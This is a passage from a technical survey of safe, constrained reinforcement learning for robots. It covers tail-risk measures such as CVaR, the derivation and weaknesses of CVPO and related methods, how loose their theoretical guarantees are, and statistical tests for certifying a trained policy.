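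Kim, Cho and colleagues suggest that SRCPO did well because it is the only method that guarantees an optimum, but the experiments do not support this explanation. The policies were neural networks, which the theorems do not cover. To give all methods the same inputs, they also removed the running cost from the networks of SRCPO and CVaR-CPO. The theory for both methods relies on this input, and without it a robot cannot become more careful after a costly start.

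In a further test, the researchers ran policies trained under CVaR, Pow and a third measure for 500 episodes each, with settings that gave similar average costs. The policies trained under CVaR had the widest gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile. This fits the idea that extra weight on the most extreme outcomes shortens the tail, although at the same $\alpha$, Pow gives no outcome more weight than the maximum under CVaR.

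### Two tail episodes in a hundred

SDAC's tests and SRCPO's main comparison used tail shares of at least 0.25. At $\alpha = 0.02$, a batch of 100 episodes contains only about two from the tail. *CVaR proximal policy optimization* (CPPO), from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022), applies CVaR to low rewards. Only episodes with rewards below a threshold enter its risk term, which the update divides by the tail share. In the batch above, the whole term would come from about two episodes, each weighted 50 times as heavily as in an ordinary average.

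We can calculate the noise for a fixed threshold $\nu$ equal to VaR. Let $m$ be the average excess over $\nu$ in the tail and $s$ the average squared excess. Over $N$ independent episodes, the variance of the CVaR estimate is

$$\frac{s - \alpha m^2}{\alpha N}.$$

For a given average and spread of the excess, the variance therefore grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. If the excess is exponentially distributed, then $s = 2m^2$. With 100 episodes, the standard error is $0.26m$ at $\alpha = 0.25$, $0.44m$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ and, at $\alpha = 0.02$, about $m$, the average amount by which the worst episodes exceed VaR.

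A critic can reduce this noise by combining information from different episodes. Suppose each half of the factory floor has a blockage on 14% of crossings, independently of the other half. Both halves then have blockages on about 2% of crossings, and these are the worst 2%. A batch of 100 contains about two crossings with both blockages, but about 14 with a blockage in each half. A critic can learn the cost of the second half from all the crossings and add it to its prediction for the first half, even if no crossing in the batch had both blockages. It also retains some of what it learned from earlier batches, though the accidents may have been different under older policies.

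The critic cannot learn about a rare event that isn't made up of more common ones, such as a sudden wheel failure, unless a recorded episode contains it. A replay buffer adds less data than its size suggests. SDAC's holds 100,000 steps, which is only 100 Safety Gym episodes. The critic's estimates of high quantiles are also noisy, because only about 2% of the targets push up an atom at level 0.98.

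The number of atoms also limits the critic's accuracy in the tail, even with unlimited data. The highest of SDAC's 25 atoms estimates the quantile at level 0.98, which is VaR at $\alpha = 0.02$, so the critic does not represent the size of costs above that quantile. If a robot incurs a cost of 100 on 1% of crossings and 10 on the others, a perfectly trained critic predicts 10 for every atom at the start of a crossing. Its estimate of CVaR at $\alpha = 0.02$ is therefore 10, but the true value is 55. Adding atoms fixes this problem but does not make up for episodes missing from the data.

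Some methods reduce noise by making an assumption about the cost distribution. SDAC computes the mean and variance from all its atoms, but then needs the formula for a normal distribution. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses extreme value theory, which models the shape of a tail from the largest observations. The method can extrapolate beyond the recorded costs, but the result depends on whether the tail continues in the same way.

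*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses how risk-averse agents explore, and *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies spectral risk control to language models trained on human feedback. *Residual Whole-Body Control for Contact-Aware Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Phase-Conditioned Motion Priors* uses a quantile critic's CVaR to adjust the Lagrange multiplier for a humanoid robot, but penalizes average cost in the policy update. This avoids a noisy CVaR gradient, but two actions with the same average cost get the same penalty, even if only one risks a very costly accident.

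The direct remedy is to collect more data. At $\alpha = 0.25$, 100 episodes provide 25 tail episodes, but at $\alpha = 0.02$ an algorithm needs 1,250 episodes to get that many. In Safety Gym, that is 1.25 million steps, a quarter of SDAC's training run on the point robot's goal task.

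## Computing a target policy first and fitting the network to it

CPO and the trust-region methods built on it search directly for new network parameters, so they have to approximate. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) introduces CVPO, which splits the update into two steps. CVPO first computes the best action probabilities for each sampled state, whether or not the network can produce them exactly. It then trains the network to match these probabilities.

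CVPO limits the average cost return, as CPO does, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still have rare episodes with very high cost. CVPO differs only in its solver, which could in principle work with any cost that adds up over steps, such as SCPO's increments or CVaR-CPO's excess over a threshold.

### Reinforcement learning as inference

Reinforcement learning usually asks which policy will earn the most reward. The *inference* view asks instead which actions the robot probably took, given that a crossing was a success. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) defines a yes-or-no variable $O$ for success and makes its probability grow exponentially with total reward. With discounting, as in CVPO, this is

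$$p(O=1 \mid \text{episode}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t / \eta\Big).$$

The constant $\eta$ is a *temperature*. At $\eta = 1$, one more unit of reward makes an episode 2.7 times as likely to count as a success, and at $\eta = 10$ only 1.1 times.

The aim is to make success as likely as possible under the policy $\pi$. Computing that probability would require a sum over every possible episode. *Expectation-maximization* (EM), a statistical method for fitting models with unobserved parts, works with a lower bound instead. For any second policy $q$, and up to a constant,

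$$\log p_{\pi}(O=1) \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where the KL divergence compares the episodes that the two policies produce. EM raises this bound in alternating steps. The *E-step* keeps the network fixed and chooses the best $q$, and the *M-step* keeps $q$ fixed and moves the network toward it.

An earlier method, maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), does this without a cost limit, and *FLAG* (2026) uses the same kind of E-step. Liu and colleagues add the limit by allowing only those $q$ that meet it. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) instead adds a second yes-or-no variable for whether the constraints hold.

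### The E-step

Let $Q_r(s,a)$ and $Q_c(s,a)$ be the critics' estimates of $Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ for reward and cost, where $\pi_k$ is the current policy. The E-step solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_q\;& \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a q(a|s)\,Q_r(s,a)\Big] \\
\text{subject to}\;& \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a q(a|s)\,Q_c(s,a)\Big] \le d_Q, \qquad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_k)[s]\big] \le \delta_E.
\end{aligned}$$

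The states come from a replay buffer. If actions are continuous, the algorithm samples a few from the current policy in each state and assigns probabilities to those.

Since $q$ is only a list of probabilities, the reward and the cost are linear in it and the KL divergence is convex. We can therefore solve the problem with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the cost limit, $\eta$ for the KL limit and $\kappa$ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $q(a|s)$ is

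$$Q_r - \lambda Q_c - \eta \log\frac{q}{\pi_k} - \eta - \kappa.$$

Setting it to zero gives

$$q(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)} \exp\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this $q$ into the Lagrangian leaves the *dual problem*, which has only two unknowns however large the network is:

$$\min_{\lambda,\eta \ge 0}\; g(\eta,\lambda) = \lambda d_Q + \eta\,\delta_E + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log \sum_a \pi_k(a|s)\exp\Big(\frac{Q_r - \lambda Q_c}{\eta}\Big)\Big].$$

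The slope of $g$ in $\lambda$ is $d_Q$ minus the expected cost of $q$, so minimizing $g$ raises $\lambda$ while $q$ is over the cost limit. The slope in $\eta$ is $\delta_E$ minus the KL divergence, so $\eta$ rises while $q$ is too far from the current policy. Because $g$ is convex, a standard solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

For example, suppose there is one state with three equally likely actions. The predicted rewards are $(1, 0.6, 0.2)$, the predicted costs are $(1, 0.2, 0)$, the cost limit is 0.25, and $\eta$ stays at 0.5.

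| $\lambda$ | $q$ | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.61, 0.27, 0.12) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | (0.39, 0.39, 0.22) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 1.23 | (0.15, 0.49, 0.36) | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.04, 0.48, 0.48) | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The solution is $\lambda \approx 1.23$. The current policy's expected cost of 0.40 is over the limit, so this update must lower the reward from 0.60 to 0.52 to meet it. The E-step still accounts for reward, which CPO's recovery step would ignore here, and the second action, which has a moderate reward and a low cost, gains the most probability.

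A user normally sets the limit $d$ for a whole episode, while $d_Q$ applies to discounted future cost averaged over states. For episodes of $T$ steps, Liu and colleagues convert one to the other with

$$d_Q = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 25 per 500-step crossing becomes about 5. This conversion assumes that costs are equally likely at every step. A cost at step 10 raises the average prediction over a crossing only about a ninth as much as the same cost at step 300, because fewer states come before it. The constraint is therefore weakest for costs near the start.

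### The M-step

The M-step fits the network to $q$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a q(a|s)\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_\theta)[s]\big] \le \delta_M.$$

Fitting the network to the target policy is supervised learning, like training a classifier, except that the labels are probabilities. This step has its own trust region, which Liu and colleagues make much smaller than the E-step's.

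In the three-action example, a network with no KL limit could match $q$ exactly. With $\delta_M = 0.005$, the best permitted policy is a mixture of 24% $q$ and 76% old policy, which is about $(0.29, 0.37, 0.34)$. Its expected cost is 0.36, so one update covers only about a quarter of the distance to the cost limit.

When Liu and colleagues removed the KL limit from CVPO's M-step, the car robot exceeded its cost limit on the task of pressing buttons among moving obstacles, and reward was low on two other tasks. They attribute this to the network overfitting the targets from the current batch.

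### What the theorems cover

By Theorem 1, the formula for $q$ gives the optimal solution of the E-step under *Slater's condition*, which here means that some $q$ meets the cost limit and lies strictly inside the KL limit. By Theorem 2, the dual problem is convex and has a unique solution if $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ both vary between actions and are not proportional to each other. The proof also has to exclude the case where $Q_r$ is a multiple of $Q_c$ plus a constant. If the solution is not unique, it is still optimal.

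These theorems are about the E-step problem, which treats the states and the critics as fixed. $Q_c$ predicts the cost of changing one action and then returning to the current policy, but $q$ changes the action at every step. Suppose the robot's expected future cost is 4 in every state, the limit is 5, and $q$ chooses actions that each add 0.02. The E-step predicts a cost of 4.02, so $q$ satisfies the constraint. With $\gamma = 0.99$, following $q$ throughout would cost $4 + 0.02/(1-\gamma) = 6$. CPO's surrogate includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ and would predict 6. CVPO therefore relies partly on correcting violations after the critics have been updated to reflect them, and the small M-step limits the size of the violations until then.

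Liu and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the lower bound on the probability of success never falls from one iteration to the next, if Slater's condition holds for both policies involved. They describe this as a guarantee of monotonic reward improvement. But the bound combines the reward of $q$ with its distance from the network, so the network's own reward can fall while the bound rises. Yan (2026), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*, claims guaranteed improvement for a similar method only within a single update, with the states, critics and multipliers held fixed.

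Proposition 2 bounds the cost of the new policy when the current one meets the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\big[(1-\gamma) + \sqrt{2\delta_M}\,\gamma\big]A_{\max}^{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\delta_M = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the possible excess is about 1,090 times $A_{\max}^C$, compared with 990 times for CPO with the same radius. The proof assumes only that the network stays within $\delta_M$ of a policy that meets the limit. It doesn't use $q$, so the same bound would hold if the target ignored cost. The proof also requires the KL divergence to be averaged over the current policy's states, but a replay buffer contains states from older policies. Yan states the bounds in terms of the largest change of policy in any state and notes that a limit on the average KL divergence does not control this change.

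Under Proposition 3, if the current policy meets the limit and $\delta_M < \delta_E$, the next E-step is supposed to have a feasible solution no matter how badly the M-step goes, because the old policy is still within the E-step's trust region. For Gaussian policies, Proposition 4 extends this to two bad updates if $\delta_M < \delta_E/8$.

The proof does not account for the next E-step using the *new* policy's $Q_c$. Suppose a bad M-step raises the robot's expected cost from 4 to 8 in every state. Taking one action from the old policy and then continuing with the new one lowers the expected cost only to 7.96, still far above the limit of 5. The old policy is therefore infeasible under the E-step's cost estimate, even though it is inside the trust region and its actual expected cost is 4.

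### When the critics or the fit are wrong

Even an exact E-step depends on the accuracy of its critics. Suppose the critic in the three-action example predicts a cost of 0.6 for the first action when the true cost is 1. The E-step then gives $\lambda \approx 1.43$ and $q \approx (0.28, 0.40, 0.32)$. The critic predicts an expected cost of 0.25 for this distribution, but the true expected cost is 0.36. Liu and colleagues list better estimates of future cost as an important topic for further work.

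Sampling too few actions causes a different error. FSRL, a library for safe reinforcement learning, samples 16 actions per state by default. If the current policy chooses a safe action only 5% of the time, all 16 samples are unsafe in 44% of cases, and $q$ then cannot shift probability toward a safe action.

The network may also be unable to reproduce $q$. CVPO's policies for continuous actions are Gaussian, so they have a single peak. Suppose a pillar stands directly ahead, and any steering value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits it. If $q$ gives half its probability to steering left at −1 and half to steering right at +1, it never hits the pillar. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it hits the pillar 38% of the time, and more training on the same target would not lower that rate.

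### Diagnosing a run

The original code's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, marks the code as deprecated and directs users to FSRL. Liu and colleagues ran a convex solver at every update, whereas FSRL by default takes one gradient step on $\lambda$ and $\eta$ per update, with a learning rate of 0.02. Starting from zero, $\lambda$ would need about 60 updates to reach the 1.23 in the example. The multiplier can therefore lag behind the policy, as in a Lagrangian method.

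FSRL also caps both multipliers at 20. If no $q$ within the KL limit meets the cost limit, the dual problem has no finite solution and $\lambda$ rises until it reaches the cap. This can happen in ordinary training. In the three-action example, with FSRL's default of $\delta_E = 0.02$, the lowest expected cost that $q$ can achieve is 0.32, so the limit of 0.25 is infeasible at first. After a few M-steps, the network's expected cost is closer to the limit, the problem becomes feasible and $\lambda$ should fall again.

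If $\lambda$ stays at the cap, there are several possible causes:

- The cost limit is unattainable from many of the sampled states. In a related method that keeps a separate multiplier for each start state, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that the multiplier grows without bound wherever no policy can meet the limit. CVPO shares one $\lambda$ across a batch, so a group of hopeless states can make the robot too cautious everywhere.
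- The cost critic predicts too much cost, or almost the same cost for every action.
- The cap is too low for the units. $\lambda$ is measured in reward per unit of cost, so a task with rewards in the hundreds may need a value above 20.

A short run with a looser limit helps test the first explanation. Comparing the critic's predictions with discounted costs from fresh episodes tests the second, and a run with a higher cap tests the third. The operator should also watch $\eta$, because once it reaches its own cap, $q$ can exceed the KL limit.

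A persistent gap between $q$ and the network suggests a problem in the M-step. FSRL logs the M-step's fitting loss, but that loss includes the spread of $q$, so it is not zero even for a perfect fit. A clearer check is to sample actions from the updated network and compare their average $Q_c$ with that of $q$ in the same states. If the average stays at 0.25 for $q$ and 0.40 for the network, the M-step may be taking too few gradient steps, $\delta_M$ may be too small, or the network may be unable to represent the target. If the two averages agree but real episodes exceed the cost limit, the critic or the conversion from $d$ to $d_Q$ is the more likely cause.

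The code in FSRL's online documentation also appears to subtract the cost term twice. It subtracts $\lambda Q_c$ from the array of reward predictions when it updates $\lambda$, and the change persists because PyTorch's `detach` does not copy the array. The code then subtracts $\lambda Q_c$ again to compute $q$. With $\lambda = 1.23$, the target in the three-action example would have an expected cost of 0.11 instead of 0.25, making the policy more cautious than the user intended. Each gradient step on the multipliers adds to the error, so taking more steps to solve the dual problem more accurately would make it worse. Copying the array before updating $\lambda$ would fix the error.

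### Reusing data and the E-step

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In one, a car had to drive around a circle without leaving a safe strip. In the others, a point robot or a car had to reach goals or press buttons among obstacles. To speed up training, they lengthened the simulator's time step, shortened the episodes and fixed the layout of the goal tasks, which makes these tasks more predictable than the standard Safety Gym versions.

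CVPO reached the same reward as the on-policy methods CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with 100 to 1,000 times less total cost over training. This gap reflects both CVPO's update rule and its reuse of old data, which the on-policy methods discard. A method that needs far fewer steps accumulates far less cost while it learns, whatever its update rule. Kim and Oh's off-policy version of CPO, which has no E-step, also had far fewer violations than its on-policy counterpart.

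The comparison with three off-policy Lagrangian methods is a better test of the E-step, because these methods also reused old data and had the same network sizes and cost-critic updates. They used a PID controller for the multiplier. CVPO met the cost limit better than they did, kept reward high and trained more steadily. The three Lagrangian methods also met the limit less reliably than the on-policy ones, so reusing data does not by itself improve the final policy's safety. Liu and colleagues report these results as curves and box plots without a table, so the size of CVPO's advantage is hard to state. The advantage also can't be credited to the E-step alone, since the Lagrangian methods had no counterpart to the M-step's trust region.

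In the last fifth of training, at least three quarters of CVPO's recorded costs were below the limit. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that CVPO satisfies the constraint in individual states, not only on average. However, the E-step averages cost over the whole batch, and the result does not rule out a tail of dangerously high costs. Policy A, which gets stuck on one crossing in ten, also keeps three quarters of its crossings well below a limit of 25.

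The E-step takes a lot of computation because it evaluates the critics on many sampled actions, and CVPO was the slowest method in Kim and colleagues' timings.

### One policy for many limits

The E-step can use the same critics to compute a target policy for any cost limit. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to train one policy that takes the limit as an input. An operator could then lower the limit when people are on the factory floor and raise it at night, without retraining.

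Their method, CCPO, first collects data with a few policies trained at different limits. It then learns critics of the form

$$Q(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} z(d),$$

where $\psi$ depends only on the state and action and $z$ only on the limit. This lets the critics make predictions for limits at which no policy gathered data. CCPO runs an E-step for each of many limits and fits one network to all the resulting targets.

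Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the average cost can exceed an unseen limit. The bound shrinks as training limits are added. It assumes that the critics factor in this way, that $z$ is close to a polynomial in $d$, and that the training limits are evenly spaced. It is the same size as the bound on the critics' error and has no extra term for a network that fails to reproduce its targets.

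Training used cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, and testing used every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. Two of the baselines, based on the off-policy algorithms SAC and DDPG, receive the limit as an extra input. The other two mix the actions of PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian policies trained at the two nearest limits. The table gives the average cost above the limit, with reward in brackets, over five seeds.

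| Task | CCPO | SAC with limit as input | DDPG with limit as input | PPO mixture | TRPO mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.6 (711) | 5.3 (774) | 2.8 (763) | 3.1 (638) | 4.5 (699) |
| Car, circle | 1.6 (406) | 12.2 (332) | 14.5 (449) | 9.1 (440) | 7.8 (461) |
| Drone, circle | 0.3 (631) | 13.2 (694) | 19.6 (735) | 0.5 (393) | 6.6 (381) |
| Drone, run | 0.2 (459) | 8.7 (356) | 11.3 (245) | 9.5 (399) | 48.0 (462) |
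| Ant, run | 3.1 (661) | 8.5 (616) | 23.7 (595) | 5.2 (636) | 0.2 (630) |

CCPO had the smallest violations on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, the ant task, the TRPO mixture was much safer than CCPO and earned only 5% less reward. Yao and colleagues also gave the TRPO mixture six training limits instead of three, but its average violation was still 12.5, compared with 0.7 for CCPO. That comparison excludes the ant task, where the mixture did best.

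Their ablation helps show what the E-step contributes. Without the variational step, reward fell by 5% to 30% and violations rose on every task, though only slightly for the car and the ant. Without the factored critics, violations rose much more on four tasks, for example from 0.3 to 8.7 for the drone flying in a circle. When adapting to new limits, safety seems to depend more on good cost predictions than on how the policy uses them.

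### Choosing a mode and a control together

Yan's H-CVPO extends CVPO to *hybrid* actions, which combine a discrete choice with a continuous one. For example, a hybrid car's controller selects a mode, electric or engine power, and then sets how much power to use. H-CVPO computes one target policy over all combinations, so it can make a mode less likely if every continuous action in that mode has a high cost. The M-step has separate KL limits for the choice of mode and for the control within each mode.

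H-CVPO also handles failures in the dual problem differently. It keeps the multipliers within fixed bounds, then checks whether the resulting $q$ meets the cost and KL limits within a tolerance. If it doesn't, H-CVPO skips the M-step and leaves the policy unchanged. This avoids training on a bad target, but a policy far over the cost limit may stay there. The E-step's cost threshold can differ from $d$ and change between updates, so a user could loosen it while the policy recovers.

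Yan compared H-CVPO with three other methods for hybrid actions on four simulated tasks, each with three cost limits and three seeds. H-CVPO had the highest average reward in all 12 settings, and its average cost was within the limit in 10. Of the other methods, a Lagrangian one met the limit most often, in 9 settings. Three seeds are too few for the averages to be reliable. On one task with a limit of 1, H-CVPO's cost averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.97, so at least one of the three policies must have exceeded the limit.

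When Yan removed the cost term from the target, 8 of the 12 settings went from meeting the limit to breaking it. On a parking task, the average cost rose from 1.06 to 51. This confirms that the E-step's cost term affects behavior, but it does not show that an E-step handles cost better than another solver would, because the ablation removed the term without substituting another way to handle cost.

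Yan also describes SafeMPO (2026), another method that builds on MPO. SafeMPO requires a probabilistic, incremental improvement in safety at each update and then clones the resulting policy into a network. Its published experiments cover only continuous actions.

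## What the guarantees are worth once implemented

Each guarantee applies to an idealized update, which differs from the one the code performs. The table shows what each method bounds and how its code departs from its theorem.

| Method | Quantity bounded | When the bound holds | Expectation or probability | Main assumptions | What the code changes or drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Average cost return | Each update, with an error term | Expectation | Exact advantages; a solvable update | Approximates the update; omits the margin for error |
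| SCPO | Highest cost in an episode | Each update, but the proof has a gap | Expectation | Exact advantages; known $A_{\max}$ | Accepts any step that doesn't raise predicted cost once over the limit |
| ASCPO | Highest cost in an episode | Each update, but the proof has gaps | Probability | Known, positive minimum variance over all policies | Tunes two constants; averages over states instead of taking maxima |
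| Canary | Cantelli's condition on mean and variance | Each update, with an error term | Probability, if the condition is met | Discount below 1; both constraints within reach | Uses no discount, which makes the error term infinite |
| TRC | CVaR from the normal formula | Each update, with an error term | Mean of the worst episodes | Normally distributed costs | Drops the error terms |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | Each update, from a bound on the difference between two policies | Mean of the worst episodes | Exact values for a given threshold | Uses learned quantiles |
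| SDAC | Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation | After finitely many updates | Expectation | Convex costs; a small enough trust region | Uses neural networks, which are not convex |
| SRCPO | Spectral risk | At convergence | Weighted mean over episodes | A separate number for every state and action | Uses neural networks; omits the running cost |
| CVPO | Average cost return | Each update, with an error term | Expectation | Exact critics; a current policy within the limit | Uses states from older policies |

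With Lagrangian methods, as Achiam and colleagues note, only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to meet the limit, so policies may exceed it during training. This matters little if all training takes place in a simulator. A bound on each update is more valuable when the robot learns on a real factory floor, provided the error term is small.

### The size of the error terms

At the settings of SCPO's experiments ($\delta = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps per episode), CPO's bound lets the average cost return exceed the limit by

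$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.99}{0.0001}\,A_{\max} = 1{,}980\,A_{\max}.$$

Suppose that beside a hazard zone the new policy shifts 10% of its probability to an action that incurs 0.5 more cost. Then $A_{\max}$ is at least 0.05, which makes the permitted excess at least 99. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, spread evenly, is 2.5 after discounting, so the bound allows a discounted cost return of at least 101.5. If no step costs more than 1, no policy can have a return above 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy.

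The identity behind CPO gives a tighter bound, even without a trust region. The change in the cost return is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times an average of expected advantages, so if the current policy meets the limit, any other policy exceeds it by at most $100\,A_{\max}$, however different the two are. CPO's bound is about 20 times larger at the settings above.

The same comparison is possible for the other methods. For SCPO, advantages add up over an episode, so the largest possible change is $1{,}001\,A_{\max}$.

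| Bound | Error term | Largest change between any two policies |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | $1{,}980\,A_{\max}$ | $100\,A_{\max}$ |
| CVPO, with $\delta_M = 0.02$ | $2{,}080\,A_{\max}$ | $100\,A_{\max}$ |
| SCPO, as published | $200\,A_{\max}$ | $1{,}001\,A_{\max}$ |
| SCPO, with the inequality corrected | $6{,}330\,A_{\max}$ | $1{,}001\,A_{\max}$ |
| SCPO, corrected for the average KL divergence used in its code | $200{,}400\,A_{\max}$ | $1{,}001\,A_{\max}$ |

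SCPO's published margin is the only one below the trivial figure, and it owes this to the faulty inequality in its proof.

CPO's bound would be tighter than the trivial one only if the KL limit $\delta$ were below about 0.00005, or 1/390 of its usual value. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the size of a policy update, each update would be about 20 times smaller. A run of 200 updates with 30,000 environment steps each would then need about 4,000 updates and 120 million environment steps.

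Tail limits make the error terms larger still. At $\alpha = 0.02$, CVaR-CPO's factor of $1/\alpha$ turns CPO's $1{,}980\,A_{\max}$ into $99{,}000\,A_{\max}$, where $A_{\max}$ now refers to the excess over the threshold. For Canary, with a discounted limit of 2.5, a mean of 1 and $A_{\max} = 0.01$, the last term of the bound alone is 3,960, while the squared limit, in the same units, is 6.25.

ASCPO's corrected variance bound is also too loose to be useful. If the largest single advantage is 0.01 and the largest KL divergence in any state is 0.02, one term of the bound is about 39,900, but the variance of a highest cost that lies between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25.

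### Why programs can't simply enforce the margin

An implementation could try to enforce the theorem's guarantee by subtracting the error term from the limit before each update. For CPO, the surrogate can predict a fall in cost of at most $100\,A_{\max}$, while the error term for the full trust region is $1{,}980\,A_{\max}$. A policy that uses the whole region would meet the tightened limit only if the current cost were already at least $1{,}880\,A_{\max}$ below the original limit. At $A_{\max} = 0.01$ that is 18.8, which is impossible when the limit is 2.5.

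SCPO's published margin is less extreme but still hard to meet. If the robot is exactly at its limit, the average predicted improvement over all visited states must be at least a fifth of $A_{\max}$. If only 5% of visited states are near a hazard and the policy changes nothing elsewhere, the total predicted improvement is at most about $50\,A_{\max}$, well short of the required $200\,A_{\max}$.

Achiam and colleagues avoided part of this problem in the guaranteed update they derived before CPO. The margin in that update depends on how far the policy moves, so it is zero for a policy that stays the same. The update therefore always has a solution if training starts from a policy within the limit. SCPO's margin instead uses the full radius $\delta$ and contains $A_{\max}$, which depends on the new policy. Solving the program requires a value for $A_{\max}$ before that policy is known, and if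 the value is positive, even the current policy can fail the constraint.

CPO omits the margin, and ASCPO tunes parts of it. For SCPO, Zhao and colleagues include the margin in the formula for the excess over the limit, but their pseudocode has no step for $A_{\max}$ and their list of settings gives no value for it.

The SCPO results suggest that the margin was small or absent. With a limit of 0, a large margin would have made nearly every update infeasible and triggered the recovery step, which ignores reward. But SCPO earned about as much reward as unconstrained TRPO in most suites.

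The methods can still work in practice. In CPO's own experiments, the average cost settled close to the limit on every task and followed it almost exactly on the simpler ones. Achiam and colleagues mostly plotted the cost with its added safety factor, because that is what CPO restricted. In a separate comparison on the true cost, they found that the safety factor made up for almost all of the approximation error, and that CPO nearly met the limit even without the safety factor. These results are evidence that the surrogate is accurate for steps of this size, but not evidence for the theorem's bound, which would have allowed far worse results.

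### Gaps that the theorems share

The theorems leave out the error in estimating costs and advantages, which can lead to a bad update. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 10 on most crossings but gets stuck on 20% of them and incurs 100. Its average cost is 28, above a limit of 25. In a batch of 30 crossings, the sample average is below 25 about a quarter of the time, and CPO then allows an update that raises the cost. This error becomes rarer with a larger batch but not with a smaller trust region.

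The bounds for TRC and ASCPO depend on the largest policy change in any state, but the trust region limits only the average change. An average KL divergence of 0.02 permits a divergence of 2 in 1% of states. In those states, the new policy could always take an action that the old one took only 14% of the time. The trust region allows this even in states beside the hazard zones, where policy changes matter most.

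$A_{\max}$ is also a maximum over all states, which nobody can compute for a neural network. A user can still log the largest expected advantage among the sampled states. Apart from critic error, the true value is at least as large, so if the logged value already makes the bound exceed the highest possible cost, the theorem guarantees nothing useful about that run.

The reward bounds of CPO and SCPO and the cost bound of CVPO hold only if the current policy meets the cost limit. An untrained network often doesn't, so these bounds may not apply early in training, when accidents are most likely. The reward bounds also allow reward to fall at every update, and these losses can add up over a run of 200 updates.

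**Recovery steps.** CPO's cost bound does not cover these steps, but its analysis still gives a weaker one. Achiam and colleagues' inequality holds for any two policies. If a recovery step does not raise the surrogate cost, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_C(\pi_k) + 1{,}980\,A_{\max}$$

at the settings above. This compares the new cost with the *current* cost rather than with the limit. A series of recovery steps could therefore keep raising the true cost without contradicting the theorem. SCPO and ASCPO use the same kind of step, and Zhao and colleagues give no separate guarantee for it in the ASCPO paper.

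### Checking a trained policy

Since the theorems can't certify a trained policy, the user has to test it. A sound test follows these steps:

1. Fix the policy, the limit, the number of test episodes and the number of violations allowed before running anything. A user who keeps adding episodes until the policy passes will eventually approve some bad policies.
2. Choose actions as in deployment. The theorems describe a policy that samples its actions at random, so results for that policy don't carry over to one that always takes the most likely action.
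3. Use new starting positions and layouts that played no part in training or in choosing settings.
4. Record the true, undiscounted cost of every episode, without any safety factor.
5. Count the episodes over the limit and compute an upper confidence bound on the violation rate.
6. Repeat the test for every policy that might be deployed. If the user picks the best of ten policies by their test results, the winner needs a fresh test.

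With no violations in $n$ independent episodes, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 150 episodes this is 1.98%. One violation in 150 raises the bound to 3.1%, and three raise it to 5.1%.

A test that allows no violations also rejects many good policies. Passing any one of the four tests in the table supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that a policy's violation rate is below 2%.

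| Violations allowed | Episodes needed | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 46% |

Averages are harder to certify. For policy A, which gets stuck on one crossing in ten, the average of 150 crossings has a standard error of 2.2 around the true value of 19. The usual confidence interval would typically support a limit of 25. But that interval relies on the sample containing enough bad episodes, and a much rarer accident could be missing from it. If all we know is that a crossing costs between 0 and 500, Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, gives a margin of 50 for 150 crossings.

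The user should also count violations during training, because a policy that ends up safe can have violated the limits many times while learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained SCPO on the task with a point robot and one pillar, the robot touched the pillar on about 0.03% of training steps, or about 1,800 of 6 million, although the final policy averaged only 0.004 contact steps per episode. With eight pillars, the training total was about 14,400 for SCPO and about 100,000 for CPO.

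These collisions are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot, even a method that kept 98% of episodes safe throughout training would have 120 unsafe episodes out of 6,000.

### When the real environment differs from the simulator

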